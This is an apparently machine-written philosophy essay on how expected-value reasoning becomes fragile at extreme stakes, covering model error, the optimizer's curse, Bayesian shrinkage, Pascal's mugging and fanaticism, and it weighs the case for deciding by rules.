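# Fragile consequentialist reasoning and the case for rules when stakes are extreme

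## What consequentialism asks, and what makes a calculation fragile

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, whether directly or through the rules that the act follows. The best-known version is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that the good to promote was happiness. Later consequentialists have added other goods, such as knowledge or fairness, and they disagree about how to add them up, but they agree that some considerations don't matter in themselves. For example, if a classical utilitarian thinks it wrong to break a promise, the reason is how breaking it will affect people afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, the past fact of having promised does not itself matter on this theory.

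Act consequentialism holds that the right act is the available one with the best consequences. Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives a case where the two can conflict. A boss asks a worker whether she left early the day before. She did, nobody saw her go, and she is nearly certain that the truth will annoy the boss and cause tension between them. If lying would have better consequences, an act consequentialist must call the lie right. A rule consequentialist compares whole codes of rules, finds that people do much better under a code that forbids lying except to prevent a disaster, and calls the lie wrong.

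### Expected value

Nobody foresees everything that an act will bring about. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager, and the bus crashes and kills the teenager. Some consequentialists accept that Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly. Others judge an act by what the agent could expect of it, and they usually make this precise with expected value: the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an act A may lead to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

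EV(A) = p₁V(O₁) + p₂V(O₂) + … + pₙV(Oₙ)

where V(O) is the value of an outcome. In Hooker's worked example, an act has a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so it narrowly beats doing nothing, if doing nothing is worth zero.

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* puts numbers on the outcomes: +90 for partial relief, +100 for a full cure and −100 for John's death. If Jill can count on the relief from A, the expected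 values are:

- Drug A: 90
- Drug B: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- Drug C: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0

Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C is the perfect cure. The case shows that doing whatever is most likely to turn out best can be a mistake. Jill would then choose B or C, since each has an even chance of being the best drug and A has none. Maximizing expected value avoids this mistake because it takes into account how bad the bad outcome is as well as how likely it is.

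A small error in Jill's estimate would also not change what she ought to do. B has a higher expected value than A only if 100p − 100(1 − p) is more than 90, which means that she would have to be more than 95 per cent confident that B was the cure, and she starts at 50 per cent. Assigning a worse value to John's death raises that threshold further. At −10,000, she would need to be about 99.9 per cent confident.

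Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends maximising expected value but denies that it is, as Jackson called it, "the obvious answer" to how one should choose in such cases. Suppose someone in charge of disease control can either save 400 of 1,000 infected people for certain or take an even chance of saving all 1,000 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 500 lives, but many people would still choose to save the 400. Zhao defends the gamble because, over a long enough series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to take the option with the higher expected value every time. The defence excludes any option that breaks a constraint, a rule against a type of act that holds even when the act would have better consequences, so it does not apply to a calculation that recommends deceiving or killing someone. It also depends on the other decisions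 in the series, and a single choice with a billion lives at stake may outweigh all of them combined.

A consequentialist need not tell anyone to do these sums. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. A criterion is a standard for what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to decide, and a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. Critics had called act utilitarianism impractical or even paradoxical to apply, and Bales answered that such difficulties are objections to a procedure, not to the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the flight of the ball but golfers need not calculate forces before a shot. An act consequentialist can therefore recommend a habit of honesty to the worker who left early and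 still hold that her honest answer was the wrong act on that occasion.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Jill knew her odds, but in many decisions nobody knows them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group. The current term is "deep uncertainty". *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the research organisation RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables or the value of the possible outcomes.

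Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, notes that the likelihood of a catastrophe is often difficult or impossible to quantify because such events are unprecedented, like climate tipping points, or extremely rare, like global pandemics from novel viruses. People produce numbers for them anyway, and these invented figures can be used in the formula just as easily as measured ones. Knight observed that a person facing a one-off case will express an opinion as a number of successes in a number of trials, then regard it like any other probability.

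### Fragile verdicts

A verdict is fragile when a change in an input too small for the agent to detect would reverse it. This depends on how far the agent's estimate is from the point where the verdict reverses, and on how finely the agent can distinguish values of the input. Jill's verdict is not fragile by this test. The verdict in Hooker's small example reverses if the chance of the good outcome drops from 40 per cent to below 37.5, so it is fragile for anyone who cannot tell 40 per cent from 37, even though very little is at stake.

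The flipping point for a probability is the break-even probability, at which an act's expected benefit equals its cost. If an act costs C and has a probability p of averting a loss L, its expected benefit is pL, and it breaks even when p = C / L. Regulatory analysts use the same quantity when they don't know how well a measure will work. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit‐Cost Analysis* (Willis and LaTourrette, 2008) uses the term "critical risk reduction" for the reduction in terrorism risk that a proposed US rule on crossing land borders would have to achieve for its benefits to match its cost.

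Suppose an official could deceive the public in a way that does harm equal to the loss of 1,000 lives but lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. The deception breaks even if it lowers that chance by one in a million (1,000 divided by a billion). A reduction of two in a million would save 2,000 lives in expectation, for a net gain of 1,000, while a reduction of 0.5 in a million would save 500, for a net loss of 500.

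The decision depends on which of those figures is nearer the truth, and no evidence the official could have would settle that. An unprecedented disaster has no record, and even a record of a million similar cases would not be enough. The chance that deception would avert no disasters in a million cases is about 61 per cent if the true rate is half in a million, and still 14 per cent if it is two in a million.

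If the disaster were smaller and would kill 2,000 people, but the deception did the same harm, the break-even probability would be one half. The official would have to judge whether lying is more likely than not to avert the disaster. Ordinary evidence would help, such as how often alarms of this kind have proved true and how people have behaved when officials misled them before. Twenty comparable cases would usually be enough to tell an eight-in-ten chance from a two-in-ten chance.

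With the cost held at 1,000 lives, the break-even probability falls as the stakes rise, and the damage from a tiny error grows:

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Break-even probability | Change in expected deaths from an error of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |

In the last row, an error of one in a million shifts the result by as much as the total harm of the deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty makes the general point that when a possible consequence is very large in value, an agent who cannot estimate its probability very precisely may have no idea which option is better. With large stakes, the choice can depend on differences in probability too small for the agent to have evidence about. But not every high-stakes verdict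 is fragile. For example, an official with solid grounds for thinking that the deception would cut the chance of disaster by one in a hundred could expect it to save ten million lives, and no plausible error would change the answer.

A defender of expected value can reply that an official torn between two figures can average them. If the official is equally confident in two in a million and 0.5 in a million, the average is 1.25 in a million. That is above the break-even point of one in a million, so the formula still gives an answer, and deceiving the public comes out ahead by 250 lives. But the average depends on how confident the official is in each figure. Giving the higher figure a weight of one-third instead of one-half lowers the average to exactly one in a million. The official now has to know which weight is right, and evidence too coarse to separate the original figures will not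 settle that either.

A fragile calculation can still be correct. If the true figure is two in a million, the deception does more good than harm in expectation, and an official who refuses gives up an expected 1,000 lives. Refusing is also risky, because it is a bet that the true figure is below one in a million. Farber warns that ignoring or marginalising potential catastrophes because nobody can quantify them may seriously skew an analysis.

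### The argument for deciding by rules

Cases like the official's suggest an argument against leaving such decisions to calculation at all:

1. At extreme stakes, calculations of expected value give fragile verdicts.
2. Agents who act on those verdicts will sometimes commit grave wrongs for nothing.
3. Agents who followed rules against such wrongs would do better.
4. Therefore, agents should decide by rules.
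5. Therefore, other people have reason to distrust agents who do not.

The complaint that some agents will deceive people "for nothing" has to mean that they will do so when the chance of averting a disaster was too small to justify it even in expectation. Even if two in a million is exactly right, the deception averts no disaster in 999,998 cases out of a million, and a consequentialist accepts that for the sake of the other two.

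Fragility alone does not show that rules would do better. If errors fell evenly on both sides of the break-even point and were equally serious on each, a rule against deception would block as much good as it prevented harm. A defender of the rule has to show that estimates tend to err in favour of the drastic act, or that rules bring benefits, such as trust, that the calculations leave out. Hooker gives a simple numerical example of the kind of result that would be enough. A procedure that leads to 990 best possible acts and ten disasters may well produce less good than one that leads to a thousand acts, each slightly short of the best.

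Other people might be right to distrust an agent who calculates, even if the agent is right to calculate. Hooker argues that people would be wise to spend much of their effort protecting themselves if they knew that their neighbours would lie or steal whenever those neighbours had convinced themselves that the calculation favoured it. They could not easily make an exception for the neighbours whose calculations were correct.

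## Errors in the estimates and in the model behind them

If errors fell evenly on both sides of the break-even point, they would give no reason to prefer a rule. But even honest and careful people make two kinds of error that are most damaging when the stakes are extreme. The first is that the whole argument behind an estimate may be wrong. The second comes from choosing whichever option has the highest estimate.

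### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a safety report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The report estimates P(X|A), the probability of X given A, but a decision depends on P(X):

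P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if this one were. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

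The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is a guess, and a lower guess would give a lower total. But to keep the total below two in a billion, someone would have to be confident that this chance is less than one in a million. The report cannot justify that confidence, because its own argument is the one assumed to be flawed.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments go wrong. Journals in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, had retracted about six papers in 100,000. If every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100, according to a statistical model. Even that is a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract only papers whose flaws somebody notices. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent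 of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Hospital staff, with patients' lives at stake, got the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

These figures are from 2008 or earlier and mostly from medicine, and physicists may well do better. But physicists also make mistakes in their theories, models and calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

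The main test case in *Probing the Improbable* is the particle collider. Some people feared that collisions might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed, over a million times the estimated risk.

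The case for safety did contain a flaw. It rested partly on the fact that cosmic rays had been colliding with matter for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to observe a world where such collisions had destroyed the planet, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but the collider had run for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

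The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create a black hole. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument of that quality in 10,000 fails, the chance of disaster given a failure must be below 0.15 per cent, and Ord and colleagues saw no grounds for that much confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small makes the first term of the formula negligible but does not reduce the second term, which covers the case where the safety argument fails.

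Independent arguments reduce the second term. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three reasons for safety: black holes should evaporate; any that did not should keep an electric charge, in which case natural ones would have had detectable effects; and if they did neither, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments that share background physics are not fully independent, so the true gain is smaller.

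When an argument puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion, doubt about the argument is more likely to raise that estimate than lower it, because the true probability can't be much lower. If the estimate were moderate, doubt could just as well lower it.

An official who accepts this reasoning will take remote disasters more seriously and so look more favorably on drastic steps to prevent them, but the formula applies equally to the argument that the steps would work. Suppose the official believes that a deception would cut the chance of a billion deaths by two in a million, while doing harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that this belief is mistaken and the deception would raise the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, perhaps because people would stop believing official warnings. The expected reduction then falls to 0.998 in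 a million, and a net gain of 1,000 lives becomes a net loss of two. If the mistake were instead that the deception would cut the risk by one in a thousand, the net gain would double to about 2,000. The possibility of model error therefore makes the official's verdict more fragile without showing whether the deception is justified.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described a bias that arises when an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate taken alone is as likely to be too high as too low, the agent will usually have overestimated the option it picks, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be picked.

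Suppose ten options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent random error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw is below x. For example, the chance that the highest estimate is below zero is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that it is below 1 is about 18 per cent. The mean of the highest estimate is about 1.54, so an agent who chooses the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by about 1.54 on average.

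The disappointment grows with the number of options, averaging 0.85 with three, about 2 with 30 and about 3.2 with 1,000. It shrinks when some options really are better than others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. In a correction to their paper, they reported that a simulation error had made the problem look too small (Smith and Winkler 2007). With three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment was 0.54, not the 0.22 they had published.

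Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and need not lead to a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best choice. But the agent can choose badly when it compares that estimate with a known cost. If each of the ten worthless options carried a certain cost of 1, at least one would seem worth choosing about 82 per cent of the time, and the agent would be wrong whenever it chose one.

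The choice can also go wrong when some estimates are rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the projects and 200 for the other half, the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

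Drastic acts tend to be unprecedented, so estimates of their benefits are rough. Someone who considers many such acts and chooses the most promising will tend to overestimate its benefits. This bias gives defenders of rules some of the asymmetry they need, and it is strongest for an agent who searches widely for ways to do good.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the option's value before the estimate comes in. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

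x / (1 + (σ/τ)²)

Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean. Suppose τ is 10. An estimate of 10 with an error of 2 shrinks to 10 / 1.04, or about 9.6. An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to 100 / 101, or about 1. The second estimate was ten times the first before shrinkage, and is about a tenth of it afterwards. In titotal's simulation, this kind of correction removed the overestimate and gave better results than any uncorrected strategy.

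But the formula depends on the shape of the prior. Extreme values are almost impossible under a normal distribution, so the correction removes nearly all of an extreme estimate as error. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, allows for rare but enormous values. The table compares the normal prior with a Cauchy prior that has the same centre and the same range for the middle half of its values.

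| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Corrected value, normal prior | Corrected value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 | 979 |

The two priors give nearly the same result for the modest estimate. In the last row their results differ by a factor of about 100, although nobody could tell the two distributions apart by looking at ordinary cases. *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors* (2026) shows that under a Laplace prior, which has an intermediate shape, the correction levels off at a fixed amount as the estimate grows.

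Shrinking estimates too much is also a mistake. Pericchi and Pérez (2011), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, discuss the baseball player Roberto Clemente, who got a hit in 40 per cent of his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. The standard correction improved the predictions for the sample of 18 players as a whole, but it pulled Clemente's estimate down to 29 per cent, and he finished at 34.6 per cent. The normal prior gave too little probability to a player as exceptional as he was. An agent who uses such a prior will likewise undervalue the rare drastic act that really would do enormous good.

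### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, the charity evaluator's co-founder, used shrinkage to argue against multiplying a series of rough guesses and giving to whichever charity comes out highest. That method gives no extra weight to estimates backed by better evidence. In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 would save two lives if spent on medical research. Taken literally, the guess implies that the person should let the child drown.

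Karnofsky argued that when donors apply a large discount to allow for error, the discount is usually still far too small. Suppose the value of a person's acts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that a new act is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. A donor who gives the claim a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless still values the act at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as the claim grows. The shrinkage formula instead gives X / (X² + 1), which is just under 1/X, so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. On this view, a stranger who threatens to harm a vast number of people unless someone pays ten dollars deserves less attention than one who threatens to harm a single person.

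Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied in the comments. He agreed that donors should adjust raw estimates, but said that a donor who does so correctly should still maximise expected value. He also denied that a normal or log-normal prior fits extreme cases like the stranger's threat. Karnofsky thought that most of his argument did not depend on the shape of the prior, but his result about the stranger does. With a Cauchy prior that has the same quartiles as his normal one, the value of the claim levels off at about 0.64 as X grows, and with still heavier tails it rises with X. However, extremely heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), which therefore used medians.

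Karnofsky also criticised a passage in *Probing the Improbable* where Ord and his co-authors apply their argument to themselves. They say that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong to raise one in a billion to one in a million, the remaining 10 per cent still leaves the probability at about one in ten million. Karnofsky saw this as another large discount that only looks cautious. But the two methods answer different questions. The paper estimates how likely a disaster is, which can justify looking harder at a remote one. The chance that a particular act would prevent the disaster is a separate estimate and needs its own correction.

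*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky, defended charities that try to prevent human extinction. Karnofsky agreed with the claim in its title, because he held that the adjustment defeats the case for such a charity only when that case rests on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, with no strong argument that the charity's work would make a difference.

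A more practical difficulty is that the prior is itself a guess. The example with estimates of 10 and 100 used a prior with a standard deviation of 10, but the ranking reverses if the standard deviation is above about 33. If an agent cannot tell whether it is 25 or 40, the verdict is still fragile after the correction. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed how much can depend on the choice of prior. He started from a published figure of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5 per cent of charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, the expected cost before looking at a particular charity was about $260 per life. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, it was about $4,500.

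When similar decisions recur, records of past ones can supply the prior. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reduced this kind of bias in evaluations at Meta. Charities rarely have such records. GiveWell multiplies the income gains found in a study of deworming by 0.13, a figure based on reasoned judgement about weak evidence rather than on measurement. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that in most such cases the data for a proper correction do not exist. Karnofsky had admitted that he could not usefully write down his prior and preferred to rely on intuition. The analyst accepted the use of intuition but objected to calling it Bayesian, because anyone who really had a prior could draw it and do the calculation.

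### Better arithmetic or rules

Someone who shrinks an estimate from 100 to 1 is still calculating expected value, only more accurately. To that extent, the remedy for both kinds of error is better arithmetic, and an act consequentialist can accept everything said about them. Refusing to use numbers does not help, because, as titotal notes, people who rank options by gut feeling also tend to overrate the option they rank first.

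Allowing for error in a probability estimate does not protect an agent from extreme claims, however, because it changes how large a promised reward must be but a large enough one still justifies accepting. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, strangers offer a character called Pascal vast rewards in exchange for his wallet. Half of them have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and he cannot tell which are which. He should therefore treat every stranger as having the average chance, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. When his first impression is 10⁻¹⁶, this correction halves the value of the offer. He should then refuse an offer that first seemed worth 1.5 times his wallet, but still accept one that seemed worth 100 times as much as his wallet. When his first impression is 10⁻²⁰, the correction makes the offer about 5,000 times more valuable.

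The case for rules is stronger where nobody can measure the prior or the error. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, argued that explicit calculation is often the wrong level of analysis, much as simulating every elementary particle would be a poor way to explain the Second World War. Broad principles, such as that good incentives and social stability are valuable, may come closer to the best outcome than explicit calculation would. Karnofsky also follows general rules. He asks for more evidence when someone asks more of him, and he gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. An agent that adopts such a policy in advance does not have to choose a prior after seeing an attractive estimate.

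But these rules are about evidence and do not single out lying or killing. They would block an honest but speculative medical project as readily as a deception, and would allow a deception whose benefits were large and well documented. A rule against deception needs evidence about deceptions. Suppose past deceptions of some type did net harm of 20 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10. With a normal prior based on that record, a new estimate of +100 with an error of 100 leaves the expected value at about −19. An estimate that rough would have to exceed 2,000 before the deception looked worthwhile, while an estimate with an error of 2 would have to exceed 0.8. For agents whose estimates are rough, the corrected calculation therefore works almost like a rule. It works less well if the record has heavy tails. With a Cauchy prior that has the same median and interquartile range, an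 equally rough estimate of 200 would be enough to justify the deception.

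## Remote possibilities and unknown effects that decide the sum

Expected value can be unstable even when an agent's estimates are unbiased, because one term may outweigh all the others combined and also be the one the agent knows least about. Suppose a health minister compares two budgets. On good evidence, the first will save 1,000 more lives than the second. The second pays for research with a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, and if the catastrophe is prevented, 10¹⁶ more people will eventually live. The research has the higher expected value if that chance is above one in ten trillion (10⁻¹³). If the minister can only place the chance between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, the expected benefit could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 lives, and further study of the 1,000 lives won't settle the choice.

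The minister at least knows that preventing the catastrophe would be good. For many other acts, nobody can tell whether the largest effects are good or bad.

### Doubling everything or losing it

In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed later that year. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, and felt very strongly that such a person should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

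Each round multiplies expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so an agent who maximises it should play, and play again after every win.

| Rounds | Expected value (start = 1) | Chance that anything is left | Number of Earths if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.2 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Cowen suggested that the policy ends in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, although the gamble usually pays very little. Bankman-Fried also cautioned that a second Earth might not double the value if people would have colonised it anyway, and that a real player would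 have to ask how anyone could know that the game was genuine. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reports that the answer came up in court, where the judge described him as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth.

Zhao defends expected value by arguing that nearly everyone would prefer its results over a long series of decisions. This defence works when gains and losses add up from one decision to the next, but not in Cowen's game, where they multiply and a single loss ends the series. A small error in the odds can also change the answer. If the true chance of doubling is 49 per cent, ten rounds reduce expected value to 0.82 of its starting level.

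### Fanaticism and the mugger

A single round involves no remote possibilities, since the chance of losing everything is nearly a half. The game becomes a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous good only when it is repeated. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as a thesis about such bets. According to this thesis, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

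Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value must prefer a probability ε of some large enough value V to a certain value v, because V only has to exceed v/ε. If v is a million lives and ε is one in a trillion, any V above 10¹⁸ lives is enough. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. It would have the higher expected value even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people with the same money.

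Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, showed how someone could exploit a person who reasons this way. The paper is a short dialogue that takes its title from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay its value many times over the next day. Pascal at first has a good reason to refuse. He thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 of getting back ten times the money, but a far smaller chance of getting back 2,000 times as much, since the man probably doesn't have it. The mugger then claims magical powers that would let him keep any promise. Pascal accepts that there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the man has such powers and would use them to keep his promise, however large it was. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, worth 100 in expectation, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

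Pascal's verdict is very fragile. He should keep his wallet if the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is below one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸), and nobody has evidence that could distinguish 10⁻¹⁶ from 10⁻¹⁹. Karnofsky's correction blocks the mugger only if the prior has thin enough tails. Disbelief in magic is not enough either, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger who asks for a pint in a pub and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday acts might affect it.

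### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to treat these problems as a defect of expected value and choose another theory. In its example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, with each trade multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1 per cent. After 693 trades, the ticket is as likely to fail as to work. After 50,000, you die that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

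Every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects must therefore have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is a larger finite payoff such that the tiny chance of it is better than the smaller payoff for sure. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** however strictly one defines a slight decrease in probability, there is some payoff for which a slight decrease outweighs any finite increase in the size of the prize.
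- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof is short and does not use expected value. If timidity is false, some increase in the prize more than makes up for each slight drop in probability. A finite number of slight drops leads from certainty to any positive probability. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect in the chain is therefore better than the first, however small its probability, which is recklessness.

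Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity for others to discuss. It is an unattractive option for someone who has to act, because an agent who accepts each of the devil's trades but prefers the first ticket to the last might pay to get the first ticket back and then make the same trades again.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence against fanaticism, which most people would call absurd. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one without risk. These results show that people wrongly round 1 per cent down to zero, which weakens any case against fanaticism that rests on intuition alone, but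 they don't show that it is wrong to round down 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson argues mainly by showing the problems with denying fanaticism. Suppose that no prize, however large, at a probability of one in a million is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but that some such prize is better than saving one life for certain. The agent will then gamble one life but not 1,000, even when the prize is also 1,000 times larger. Wilkinson finds this inconsistent, because the two choices have the same structure and, if total value is what matters, each life counts the same. Suppose instead that no prize at that probability is better than even a trivial sure good. The agent's rankings must then jump somewhere between one in a million and certainty. In that range there will be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, where no prize at the lower one is better than even a tiny benefit at the higher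 one.

Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, rejected the demand for consistency across scales, arguing that an agent's attitude to risk may reasonably depend on how much is at stake. People do become more careful as the stakes grow, and this isn't obviously a mistake. The usual explanation is that a person's thousandth dollar is worth less than the first, but a totalist cannot say this about the thousandth life.

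Wilkinson's most surprising argument concerns events that the agent cannot affect. Suppose that a safe option adds one life and a risky one has a one-in-100 chance (set high to keep the arithmetic readable) of adding some vast number. An agent who rejects fanaticism at these odds prefers the safe option. But the agent doesn't know how much value the world contained in the past, such as in ancient Egypt. Suppose that uncertainty follows a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, centred on zero with a scale of 100 lives. The chance that the world's total value is zero or more is then about 50.3 per cent with the safe option and 50.5 per cent with the risky one. If the prize is large enough, the risky option also has the better chance of reaching every other total. An option that is likelier to reach every level of value is surely better, a principle known as stochastic dominance. So uncertainty about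 the past requires the agent to switch to the risky option.

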